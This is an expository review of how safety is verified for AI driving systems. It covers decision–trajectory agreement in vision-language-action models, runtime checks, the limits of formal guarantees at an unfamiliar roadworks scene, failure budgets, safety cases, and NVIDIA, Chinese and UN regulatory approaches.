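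Zheng and colleagues used the same rules to measure agreement and to compute the reward, so the 98.8% agreement shows how well the model learned to satisfy those rules. The rules are coarse. They count both a left turn and a left lane change as "left", so reasoning that calls for a left lane change would match a trajectory that turns left into a side street. They also don't account for the road, so reasoning that calls for staying in the lane would apparently not match a trajectory that follows the lane around a sharp bend.

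### Building the trajectory from the decision

In *Commit2Drive*, a language model picks one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) with a target, such as "stop within 16 m". A lookup table and a small network convert the decision and target into numbers, which the planner uses to produce the trajectory. A fixed rule then labels the trajectory with one of the same four decisions. The label is "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s, "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed falls or rises by more than 1 m/s, and "keep" otherwise.

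Giving the planner the decision does not make it obey. *Commit2Drive* proves this with a short argument. Let *x* be the scene, *c*(*x*) the decision of the human or program that drove the training examples, and *P*(*x*, *c*) the planner's trajectory for scene *x* and decision *c*. Each scene in the training data comes with only one decision, so a second planner,

*P*′(*x*, *c*) = *P*(*x*, *c*(*x*)),

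which works out the decision from the scene and ignores the one it receives, produces the same trajectories on all the training data. Training cannot tell the two planners apart.

The solution is to train the planner on several decisions for the same scene. The researchers kept the path from each recording but changed the speed along it to simulate stopping, slowing or accelerating. They dropped versions that would have hit another road user or broken one of three traffic rules. This left an average of 2.7 trajectories per scene, and only the decision indicated which one to produce, so the planner had to use it. Without these extra trajectories, the plan contradicted the decision in 25% of frames, up from 2%.

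On ten simulated routes, the complete system's plan contradicted its decision in 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. Some of that gap may come from translating MindDrive's wording into the four categories, since its most common conflict was between a decision to hold a steady speed and a plan to accelerate. When decisions and plans were compared only on whether the car would yield, they conflicted in 0.8% of frames for the complete system and 18.8% for MindDrive. The conflicts can still be serious. In one run, MindDrive's decision was to hold a steady speed in five logged frames while its plan was to accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 s after the last of those frames.

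The researchers also forced each decision on the planner. Its trajectory followed the forced decision at least 99% of the time, compared with about 30% for MindDrive. For speed, this is much better evidence that the decision causes the trajectory than any of the results for Alpamayo. *Commit2Drive* does not cover steering, because the route instruction already determines MindDrive's choice of path.

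### A plan can match and the car still not stop

The car's actual motion over the following seconds contradicted the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, even though the plans almost always matched that decision. A car carries out only the start of each plan before the next one replaces it. For example, each plan might keep the current speed for one second and then brake to a standstill, which matches a decision to stop. If a new plan arrives every half second, the car never starts braking.

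SimLingo, another driving VLA, showed the opposite pattern on the same routes. Its text contradicted its plans in 59.6% of frames but the car's motion in only 19.4%. SimLingo's text would be more useful to a passenger who wants to know what the car is about to do, although it does much worse on the measure that *Commit2Drive* improves. The check in Yu's monitor also compares text with a single plan, so it too can miss contradictions between the text and the car's motion.

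### What it takes to guarantee agreement

Neither the rewards nor the extra training trajectories guarantee anything about the next scene. *Commit2Drive* acknowledges that its agreement is learned and not guaranteed. The researchers checked the plans over their full three seconds and found no contradictions in 1,769 frames. If the frames were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the contradiction rate is below about 0.17%, but they come from only ten routes.

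As with a language model's manoeuvres, a guarantee requires a runtime check and a fallback. *Commit2Drive* already has a rule that could be used for the check, though its tests did not include a runtime check. The guarantee would be that, for every possible image, either the plan that reaches the controls matches the stated decision or the car follows its fallback. This needs no assumptions about the network, because the rule depends only on the plan and the decision. Yu's monitor could not support this guarantee, because its judge is a learned model that missed at least three of the 26 mismatches.

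The check would guarantee only a modest property. If a car is travelling at 14 m/s, a plan to be travelling at 12.5 m/s three seconds later counts as "slow", even with a child on the road 20 m ahead. Checking the target speed or stopping distance as well would make the check stricter. To prevent the car from endlessly postponing a stop, the check would also have to compare each plan with earlier decisions.

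Jain and colleagues tried to make the car's path agree with facts stated by a vision-language model, rather than with the model's decisions. The model listed facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the first required stop. A conventional planner, which they did not retrain, proposed 32 paths, and a program removed those that contradicted the list. If no path was left, the car kept the planner's original choice, so agreement was not guaranteed. An emergency stop in such cases would have provided that guarantee.

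On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6. To test whether the facts caused the improvement, Jain and colleagues compared the check with a version that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without using facts. The difference was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the improvement may have come from changing the path alone. When the check used exact facts from maps and annotations, the difference was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero.

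The stated facts were often wrong. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 frames where the check changed the path. In tests on real images, the model missed about a third of red lights, and a check based on the model's list would let the car drive through those lights.

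## What an unfamiliar road scene does to each guarantee

A check that removes every path through a red light, like the one Jain and colleagues tested, relies on the light being in force. But police officers and road workers can overrule signals and direct vehicles through nonstandard lanes, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails*.

Suppose a car with every safeguard described so far reaches such a place at dusk, in a country where traffic drives on the right. Roadworks have closed its lane for 60 m, and cones lead into a temporary lane on the left of the centre line, where oncoming traffic normally drives. The permanent traffic light in front of the works is red. A worker in a reflective jacket waves the car past the light and into the temporary lane, while a colleague at the far end holds back oncoming traffic. The car should follow the cones at about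 5 m/s, which takes 12 seconds.

### The verified images and the calibration data

The steering proof by Ghalan and colleagues covers blends of a clear image and a disturbed image of the same place. Neither image contains a worker or cones, so no blend does either. The frame from the car's camera is therefore outside the verified set.

A real frame would almost never be in the set of images that the guarantee covers. For the highway networks, the set at each camera position is a line in a space of 7,056 dimensions, and moving the camera a few centimetres produces an image off that line. The bounds matched the simulated laps, which suggests that the verification results also apply to nearby images, but no lap included a closed lane.

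The verified property would also be the wrong one here. It limits how far a disturbance can shift the steering from the network's output for a clear image of the open road. A network would therefore stay within the limit if it ignored the cones and drove straight into the roadworks, and would probably exceed it if it obeyed the worker.

The statistical bound fails less visibly. Suppose the engineers calibrated a 0.4 m bound on position error using 999 trips, none of which passed through roadworks like these. The error may well stay below 0.4 m on the new trip, but the 99% probability does not apply to that trip.

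Adding such trips to the calibration data restores the assumption but doesn't help much, because the 99% is an average over all trips. If one trip in 2,000 includes a worker directing traffic, the error could exceed the bound on every such trip and the 99% guarantee would still hold. A separate 99% bound for these trips would need at least 99 of them, which means recording about 198,000 trips in total.

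Even a valid bound might cover the wrong quantity. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys perception contracts. The state in such a contract might include the worker's position but not the meaning of his wave, so the contract could hold even when the car misreads the wave.

The vision-language models that researchers have tested are likely to misread traffic gestures. According to *SafeGesture* (2026), Bossen and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39 for these models at classifying gestures, against 0.70 for an expert baseline. They tested no frontier model, so the best current models may do better. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes what seem to be the same tests, on acted and real gestures, and concludes that vision-language models are not yet reliable enough for safety-critical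 decisions.

### Other vehicles on the wrong side

Some consistency constraints still hold at the roadworks, such as a limit on how fast two vehicles can approach each other, but constraints about road layout may not. Suppose the engineers had included the rule that any moving car left of the centre line is oncoming. The worker has just waved the car ahead across that line, and it is moving away. Perception reports this correctly, but the monitor raises an alarm because the report breaks the rule. The proof that a violation reveals an error does not apply here, because it assumes the constraint is true.

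An output layer that enforces the constraint would do more harm than the alarm, because it would have to change a correct label and might relabel the car ahead as oncoming.

For the checker that predicts other traffic, the limit of 12 m/s² on acceleration still holds, but the prediction doesn't account for the second worker, who is holding back oncoming traffic. In the 12 s that the car needs to get through, an oncoming vehicle that accelerates at this limit up to 50 km/h could travel about 159 m. To approve the whole passage, the checker would have to confirm that no such vehicle was within about 220 m, which it can't do at dusk with an excavator in the way. It therefore rejects the correct manoeuvre, and the car stops.

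A checker that uses the most likely paths would predict that a waiting vehicle will stay where it is, so it would approve the manoeuvre. The car's safety would then depend on the worker at the far end, and the checker has no information about that worker.

### The red light and the written reasoning

The usual rule for a red light is

G (red → ¬enter),

where "enter" means driving past the light. The rule forbids what the worker is asking the car to do. An engineer could add an exception:

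G ((red ∧ ¬directed) → ¬enter).

The proposition "directed" is true when perception reports that someone with authority is waving the car on. The exception lets the car obey the worker, but it makes a perception error more dangerous. A car that misread a gesture would still stop at a red light under the original rule, but with the exception it might drive through because a pedestrian waved to a friend.

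The rule against crossing the centre line needs an exception too. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a similar conflict, in which a badly parked vehicle blocks a lane beside a solid double line. Unless the lane is wide enough for two cars with a metre between them, the automated car has to cross the line, pass too close or wait. Engineers can rank the rules in advance only for conflicts they foresee.

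The agreement check depends on the map. The lane-aware monitor by Yu and colleagues measures sideways movement from the mapped lane centres, but the map does not show the temporary lane. If the model writes that it will stay in its lane, meaning the one between the cones, a correct trajectory would appear to drift a whole lane to the left, and the judge could raise a false alarm.

Tests on real roadworks show that a model can describe a closure correctly and still steer into it. In *SAGE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on recordings from American cities and tested it on 2,306 further episodes. When the model named the side that the works occupied, it was right 92.7% of the time, but 2.25% of its paths would have ended on the hazard side.

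Liu and colleagues therefore use the model's path only to help choose among 120 paths from a separate geometric program. Another program then checks the chosen path against rules based on the American manual for traffic signs and cones. The full system reduced violations of these rules by 37% compared with choosing by geometry alone. It does not guarantee compliance, because it keeps the original path if no sufficiently similar path passes the check. The check also relies on the side given in the model's output, so a wrong output could make it reject a safe path. Liu and colleagues tested only the shape of the path, not the car's speed.

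### When every check passes

The car could wait at the red light. Its position estimates would be accurate, its outputs consistent and its path free of collisions. It would obey the original rule, and its trajectory would match the sentence "stop for the red light". Every check would pass even though the worker kept waving and the traffic behind the car, perhaps including an ambulance, could not move.

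Every check could also pass just before a crash. Suppose the worker is waving at a van in a side road, and his colleague has just released the oncoming traffic, which is still out of sight. The car locates the worker correctly but wrongly reports that he is directing it ("directed"), so the rule with the exception allows it to enter the left lane. The model writes that it will follow the worker's signal into that lane, and the trajectory does so. A checker that considers only the most likely paths of visible vehicles finds no conflict.

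No check tested the one false report. The traffic rule relied on it, and the agreement check compared the trajectory with reasoning based on the same mistake.

### Joining the guarantees

Each guarantee covers only part of the car, so engineers have to combine them to prove anything about the whole car. The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) explains that engineers describe each component by what it assumes about the rest of the system and what it guarantees. They can then prove that the components work together without looking inside them. This is useful because competing companies often supply parts of the same car and may not disclose how those parts work.

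A simple chain might look like this:

- Perception assumes that the road resembles its calibration data. It guarantees that every obstacle is within 0.4 m of its reported position.
- The planner assumes this accuracy. It keeps its path 1 m from every reported position, which guarantees a drivable path at least 0.6 m from every real obstacle.
- The controller assumes a drivable path. It guarantees that the car stays within 0.1 m of that path.

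Together, these statements prove that the car stays at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 m from every obstacle, because each component's guarantee establishes what the next one assumes.

Engineers can also work backwards from a requirement for the whole system. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, PACTI, that takes this requirement and the controller's contract and computes what perception must achieve. The engineer can set a minimum probability of meeting the requirement, because few real networks could meet it every time.

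The first assumption in the chain has no component behind it. No part of the car can guarantee that the road resembles the calibration data. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, therefore distinguish an abstract guarantee, which engineers prove about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is true of the real system:

(abstract guarantee holds) ∧ (assumptions hold) ⇒ (operational guarantee holds).

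Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and labelled each with one or more subjects. Only 8.5% of the labels concerned sensing or perception, while 53.8% concerned the mathematical model. Assumptions about human behaviour were rare, partly because the survey left out research on interaction with people. The team concludes that many analyses assume reliable sensing without stating it. An engineer who relies on such a proof may not know that it doesn't apply when the car fails to perceive a road worker correctly.

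### A failure budget

Statistical guarantees add up along a chain. Suppose four components (perception, prediction, planning and control) each break their guarantee in at most 1% of episodes even though their assumptions hold. An episode here is one trip. By the union bound, the whole chain fails on at most

1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 4%

of trips, provided that the assumption about the road always holds. The components' failures need not be independent. If they were, the chain would fail on up to 3.94% of trips, and if all four always failed on the same trips, the figure would be 1%.

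A failure every 25 trips is far too many, but the same calculation works with a stricter limit. To allow one failure in 100,000 trips, engineers could let each component fail on one trip in 400,000.

The budget also needs an entry for trips on which the assumption about the road fails:

P(chain fails) ≤ P(road assumption fails) + the sum of the component failure rates.

If one trip in 2,000 includes a scene like the roadworks, the total rises by 0.05 percentage points. That takes it from 4% to 4.05% under the loose budget, and from 0.001% to 0.051% under the strict one, where unfamiliar scenes then account for 98% of it. As the components improve, the total depends more on how often unfamiliar scenes occur, which no proof about the components can establish.

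One unfamiliar scene can also break several assumptions that look unrelated. Because of the roadworks, the signal no longer applies, the map is wrong, traffic uses the other side of the road and the calibration data contain nothing similar. If these four assumptions each failed independently on 1% of trips, they would all fail together on one trip in 100 million. But the roadworks break all four on one trip in 2,000, which is 50,000 times as often.

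The sum for the chain is still valid, but backups can fail together, as detectors can in the same fog. The planner, the rule check and the agreement check may all depend on the same misread wave.

### Excluding, detecting or stopping

Manufacturers could exclude roadworks from the operational design domain. For some conditions, a safety proof can help set the domain's limits. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the proof succeeds. Researchers have used it to find the light levels and sun angles at which an automated aircraft landing is safe.

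A car can measure the light, but it can avoid roadworks only if it knows where they are. Public data shared in an American format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, can show that a lane has closed or shifted left. These data may be late or incomplete, so the car also has to recognise closures itself. According to Liu and colleagues, a Waymo recall in June 2026 documents vehicles that drove past closure signs or between cones into closed construction areas. A car whose domain excludes roadworks does not have to drive through them, but it still has to notice them in time to stay out.

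Another remedy is a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm above a threshold. Suppose one detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes, raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary trips, and monitors a fleet that makes 200,000 trips. At one unfamiliar scene in 2,000 trips, the results would be:

| | Trips | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With an unfamiliar scene | 100 | 95 |
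| Ordinary | 199,900 | 1,999 |

Only 95 of 2,094 alarms, or 4.5%, would be genuine. Still, the car would meet an unfamiliar scene without warning on only one trip in 40,000, compared with one in 2,000 without the detector. For about half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05% of trips. A detector that checks ten frames a second would need an even lower rate per frame.

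The 95% detection rate in this example would also depend on which unfamiliar scenes the engineers had collected for testing. A strange object is probably easier to detect than a new combination of familiar ones. The training images may contain plenty of red lights, cones and people with raised arms, so a frame that combines them could look ordinary even though its meaning is new. Mitra and colleagues list combining such detectors with probabilistic models of perception as future work.

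After an alarm, the usual safe fallback is a minimal risk condition, in which the car slows, pulls over or stops. Tandon and colleagues collected cases where stopping created a new problem. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, an automated car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. These individual incidents show that a stopped car is not always safe for others, though not how often stopping does more harm than good.

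At the roadworks, whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops. Stopping before the light causes a queue, but a car that stops halfway along the temporary lane could meet oncoming traffic head-on once the second worker lets that traffic through. Stopping in the lane therefore could not serve as the fail-safe plan that Lin and colleagues' proof requires. The car would have to resolve any doubt about the gesture before entering the lane, or have a fail-safe plan that takes it out at the far end.

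The car could also ask a remote operator to interpret the gesture. Tandon and colleagues favour more human guidance of this kind, but note that current remote assistance causes delays and gives emergency crews extra work. If the operator approves the manoeuvre, its safety depends on the operator's judgement as well as the proof.

### How far guarantees can reach

Researchers disagree about whether such problems permanently limit guarantees for AI in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects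 that such a proof applies to the model, and that nobody can describe the physical world in enough detail for strong guarantees to hold there.

The road-worker scene illustrates Dickson's objection, since a world model in which red lights always apply would support a correct proof of the wrong behaviour. Engineers could make the model more cautious by allowing for the possibility that any vehicle may use any lane and any person near the road may cancel a signal. A proof based on that model would hold at the roadworks, but the car could rarely move, because an oncoming vehicle could appear in its lane at any time. For the car to make progress, engineers have to assume more about other people, and each extra assumption can fail.

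For driving, the disagreement is mostly about how much engineers can gain within a limited domain. Mitra and colleagues believe simplified models and component-by-component proofs can make verification practical for systems with advanced neural networks. They concede that the guarantees hold only within a narrow operational design domain, because researchers build the simplified models of perception from existing data.

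Burgio and colleagues are more cautious because the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of components, and a simplification that makes the proof manageable may leave out critical behaviour. They also think it is hard to guarantee in practice that the assumptions are accurate. They therefore recommend combining formal verification with testing, which is compatible with Mitra's position.

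Zheng and colleagues are the most optimistic, expecting layers of symbolic reasoning to help cars adapt to unseen scenes. They aim for formal guarantees at every level, from combining sensor data to planning the route. So far, their evidence comes from training a network to produce video descriptions that fit written specifications, using three general video datasets. This supports the idea that logic can guide training, but the experiments didn't test a guarantee on a road.

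A manufacturer could also add scenes with road workers to the training data and retrain the network. The car would probably handle the next worker better, but the old network's proofs and error bounds would not automatically apply to the new one. According to Mitra and colleagues, how to transfer a proof from one version of a network to the next is an open question.

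## What manufacturers and regulators accept as evidence of safety

No one has formally proved that a whole car with learned perception and planning is safe, so manufacturers need other evidence that it is safe enough for public roads. The most obvious evidence is a long record of driving without serious accidents.

### How far a car has to drive

Suppose fatal accidents happen independently of each other at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of having none in *N* kilometres is then e^(−λ*N*). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

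e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *N* ≈ 3/*N*.

If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

The bound 3/*N* falls to the motorway rate of one fatal accident per 662 million km only after the car has driven 3 × 662 million km, or about 2 billion km, without a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 100,000 km a year would take 20 years to drive that far. If the fleet had one fatal accident in that time, the required distance would rise to about 3.1 billion km.

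The published figure of 6.62 billion km, which Ghalan and colleagues cite, is larger because it allows for some fatal accidents during the test. A realistic test has to allow for them because a car can be safer than human drivers and still have fatal accidents. Human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average over that distance. By chance, they would have four or fewer only 2.9% of the time, but five or fewer 6.7% of the time. The car can therefore have at most four if the test is to demonstrate an improvement at the 5% level.

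Even then, a car twice as safe as human drivers would have five on average and would pass only 44% of the time. Its chance of completing the 2 billion km without a fatal accident is lower, at 22%.

Both distances also apply only if the car stays the same throughout. If the manufacturer retrains the network after a year, the earlier kilometres are evidence about the old network. NVIDIA also considers it impractical for any test fleet to demonstrate a rate of one critical event in tens of millions of hours, according to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*. At one event in 10 million hours, the same formula requires 30 million hours without one, which would take 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night.

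### Comparing common crashes

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they can show much sooner whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million km on certain streets, and a driverless fleet has 50 in 100 million km, where human drivers would have had about 100. With 95% confidence, the fleet's rate is between 34% and 63% lower. The same distance would reveal almost nothing about deaths, because at the motorway rate human drivers would have an 86% chance of covering it without a fatal accident.

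The robotaxi company Waymo has enough driverless mileage for comparisons with human drivers. Data from California's Department of Motor Vehicles up to February 2024 indicate that its driverless cars in San Francisco were at least as reliable as human ride-hail drivers working under the same conditions. A national average would be a poorer comparison because it would include motorways and country roads, where the robotaxis did not drive.

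Unlike the guarantees in the earlier sections, crash rates don't require anyone to list the assumptions that might fail. They include every crash, whether the cause was a missed pedestrian, a bad manoeuvre or a misread gesture. But they are averages over past trips with past software. They don't show that the car handles rare situations well, and a fleet with a good overall record can still have a serious weakness. Waymo's June 2026 recall, for example, concerned cars that drove into closed construction areas.

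Crash statistics for driverless cars only become available once the cars are on the road, so a manufacturer that has yet to deploy them has to argue for their safety from tests, analysis and design.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole car into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The stopping example from the first section could form one branch of the safety case for a car that drives at up to 50 km/h on dry roads.

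| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car stops in time if the claims below are true | Proof |
| The brakes achieve at least 6 m/s² | Brake tests on the road surfaces in the domain |
| The car reacts within 0.5 s | Timing measurements under full computing load |
| Perception reports the obstacle in time and within 3 m of its true distance | Statistical bound from labelled drives |
| The car does not drive on wet roads | Tests of the rain sensor and the software that ends the trip |

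The proof supports only the claim in the first row. The other rows list the proof's assumptions, each of which needs another kind of evidence. This layout makes the weakest claim easy to see, which here is the claim about perception.

Several standards guide manufacturers in building such arguments. Ghalan and colleagues summarise how they divide the work:

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the brake computer. It assigns requirements to components whose ways of failing engineers can list. The strictest of its four levels is ASIL D.
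- ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. A camera and its network can both work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun.
- ISO/PAS 8800 extends the argument to AI components. For the same pedestrian, an assessor might ask whether the training data included enough scenes with a low sun.
- UL 4600 deals with the autonomous product as a whole and the safety case for it.

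According to Ghalan, all four require a list of what can go wrong, but the end-to-end networks that drive best are the hardest to analyse in this way. ISO 26262 cannot accommodate machine learning without being adapted. For now, companies mostly test, fix what fails, test again and put the results into a safety case.

### Where a proof could count

Formal results are easiest to use as safety evidence when the software is conventional. Ghalan and colleagues note that engineers have written machine-checked proofs for a C compiler and the core of an operating system, and that such methods remain relevant for certifying deterministic components under ISO 26262. The small checkers that accept or reject a language model's manoeuvre are deterministic components of this kind. For example, a safety case could use the proof about Prebet's checker to support the claim that the car never follows too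 closely, if other evidence supported the proof's assumptions about braking and perception.

Ghalan's team proposes its steering bounds as evidence of how the networks behave in conditions not covered by test drives. If a safety case relied only on laps in clear weather and full fog, the bounds could supply the missing evidence about intermediate levels of fog. The case would also have to justify the reaction horizon and the blended images, because the verification results depend on both.

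The team also notes that anyone with a car can test it, but computing a bound requires the network's trained weights. An outside assessor could confirm the bound only if the manufacturer handed over the weights.

### What NVIDIA has designed and what others have assessed

NVIDIA, which supplies computers, software and models to many carmakers, groups its safety work under the name Halos. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes Halos as a combination of hardware, software and design principles with an "algorithmic safety layer". In the March 2025 announcement of Halos, Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on automated driving, said such a system matters because end-to-end driving systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". This means engineers cannot combine separate guarantees about perception, planning and control when a single model does all three.

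The conventional software in Halos is meant to compensate for this. NVIDIA (2026) introduced Halos OS in March as a production-ready safety foundation for Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within the conditions they are designed for. Response.jp's *日産やいすゞなどの大手自動車メーカー、レベル4自動運転車開発に採用* (2026) describes three layers that combine safety middleware and safety applications on top of DriveOS, an operating system certified to ASIL D. NVIDIA's *AI Trust Center* adds that Halos OS includes "AI guardrails".

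These statements describe a design. A guardrail that rejects dangerous trajectories from Alpamayo could support a guarantee like the one Lin and colleagues proved for manoeuvres, but only if NVIDIA specified which property it enforces, which assumptions about perception it relies on and what the car does after a rejection. ASIL D certification of the operating system makes it less likely that a software fault will stop the guardrail from running, but it is not evidence that the guardrail can detect a dangerous trajectory.

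Outside assessors have examined parts of NVIDIA's Drive Hyperion platform. According to Automotive World's *Nvidia Drive Hyperion platform achieves critical automotive safety and cybersecurity milestones*, by January 2025 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified NVIDIA's engineering processes for cybersecurity. It had also found that DriveOS 6.0 conformed to ASIL D, though the certificate was still pending. TÜV Rheinland had assessed NVIDIA's driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. That software was a "level 2+" system, which assists a human driver who remains responsible, so the assessment cannot substitute for an assessment of a driverless car with a VLA.

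NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab for companies that build on its platform. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab for inspections against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, among other standards. Accreditation is a check on how the lab works, but the lab still belongs to NVIDIA, whose platform the inspected products use.

In autumn 2026, NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation) at its conference in Berlin. Motor1 describes it as a set of tools and procedures for collecting evidence from simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and cars already in service. Engineers define each scenario by measurable conditions and pass criteria, so that they can repeat a test and trace a result. A scenario might be an unusual construction site, which the simulator can reproduce without endangering anyone.

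Halos SAFE organises evidence into documentation that a carmaker can use when applying for approval, but the carmaker still has to produce that evidence. Halos SAFE is not a certification and does not guarantee that a car is safe, as Motor1 points out. Mercedes, Volvo and JLR are among the companies taking part, and Mercedes is building Alpamayo and Halos into its operating system.

NVIDIA presented its newest Alpamayo model, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that it still needs testing and validation on board a car in real conditions, including evidence that it can handle unpredictable traffic and bad weather. The magazine also suggests that the model's written explanations could help a court judge why a car made a manoeuvre. That seems premature, because deleting Alpamayo 1.5's written explanations hardly changed its trajectories.

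In these documents, NVIDIA claims to have certified processes and components, a designed safety layer and a method for gathering evidence. It gives no measured accident rate for a driverless car running Alpamayo and no proof about how the model drives.

### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, on 30 July 2026. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask the user to take over. TechNode reports that the standard applies to passenger and freight vehicles from 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The new standard covers the driving task, communication with the user, remote assistance and the manufacturer's safety assurance. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, when it announced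 the standard, told carmakers to build safety systems covering the whole process before they deploy such cars.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and claims no authority for it, relays the ministry's description of three layers. The manufacturer needs a process for managing safety throughout the car's life and a safety file, the Chinese term for a safety case. The driving system must perform at least as well as a qualified, attentive driver. Inspectors then review the process and the file, and run tests to confirm the claims in the file. Other national standards specify how to test on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

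According to the self-published column *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026), a safety file includes the hazard analysis, the limits of the operational design domain, the response to faults and the test data. 车市新探 also reports that manufacturers must finish validating each function before delivery and may not use customers' cars as a test platform.

None of these accounts lists formal verification as a requirement. An earlier summary, IGARR's *China* (2026), likewise lists the assessment methods as a review of the manufacturer's assurance, an evaluation of the safety case, and conformity tests. A manufacturer could presumably include a proof in its safety file, but can apparently comply without one.

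The required level of performance, "as well as a qualified and attentive driver", is sensible but would be hard to use in a proof. Nobody can write it as a formula, for the same reason that nobody can write one for a pedestrian. It is also stricter than matching the accident rate of all drivers, which includes drunk and distracted ones. If attentive drivers had half the average rate of fatal accidents, the distance a system must drive without a fatal accident to show that it matches them would double to about 4 billion km.

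Three further drafts are directly relevant to the systems in the earlier sections. A bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law would require an automated car to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before the manufacturer could produce or import it. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that a mandatory standard for such a test entered public consultation in September 2026. Such a test checks chosen situations, whereas the model checker in the school-bus example explored every combination in its model. In November, the national committee for automotive standards published draft guidance on testing end-to-end driving systems. The guidance would not be binding, but it shows that Chinese regulators see a need for separate methods for these systems.

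### The United Nations regulation

A United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a parallel text that countries can turn into national rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Regulation No. 185 will take effect in every country that is party to the underlying agreement and has not objected or opted out, according to a notification of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

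The draft global regulation's central requirement resembles China's. A driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. According to the Chinese ministry, its standard covers all the core technical requirements of the global text and adds some national ones.

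To show that they meet the requirement, manufacturers have to run a safety management system, which auditors examine, and write a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other duties in the global text as simulation, track and road tests, and a programme for monitoring and reporting after the cars go on sale. The drafts also included a framework for judging whether the tests are credible, which matters for simulation because a simulated pedestrian may be easier to detect than a real one.

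The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the approach avoids a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. None of these summaries lists formal verification among the duties, so this regulation does not seem to require it either.

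Regulators have good reasons to be flexible. A fixed set of tests would quickly go out of date, and manufacturers could train their models to pass it. But flexibility also leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. The forum's members have already proposed a second phase, with final draft amendments due by January 2029.

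### When the manufacturer writes the argument

A manufacturer has a commercial interest in what its safety case concludes. It chooses the claims, the tests and the wording, and its engineers may look harder for evidence that the car is safe than for evidence that it is not. The safety case could omit an important hazard even if every statement in it is true.

Research papers can claim more than their evidence supports, even though researchers usually have less at stake than manufacturers. Two examples are Wei and AbdAlmageed's guarantee of collision avoidance and the improvement reported in LAD-VF's abstract. A reader can catch both errors by comparing the claims with the data, and an independent audit of a safety case should make the same comparison. Formal results are relatively easy to audit because a program can check the proof and the assumptions are explicit, but people still have to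 judge whether those assumptions hold on the road.

An audit is less effective at finding what the file leaves out. If the manufacturer never considered a road worker who waves cars past a red light, the argument may look complete to an auditor who hasn't considered one either. Auditors are more likely to find such gaps if they choose some of the test scenarios themselves. They also need access to the test data and preferably to the networks' weights, and they should not depend on the manufacturer for future business.

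Monitoring cars in service can reveal hazards that everyone missed, but only after the public has been exposed to them. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million km a week and has one injury crash a week on average, until a software update doubles the rate. The operator investigates if there are 16 or more crashes in ten weeks, a threshold that the old software would reach about 5% of the time. The new software has an 84% chance of reaching it, but by the end of the ten weeks it will have caused about ten extra injury crashes.

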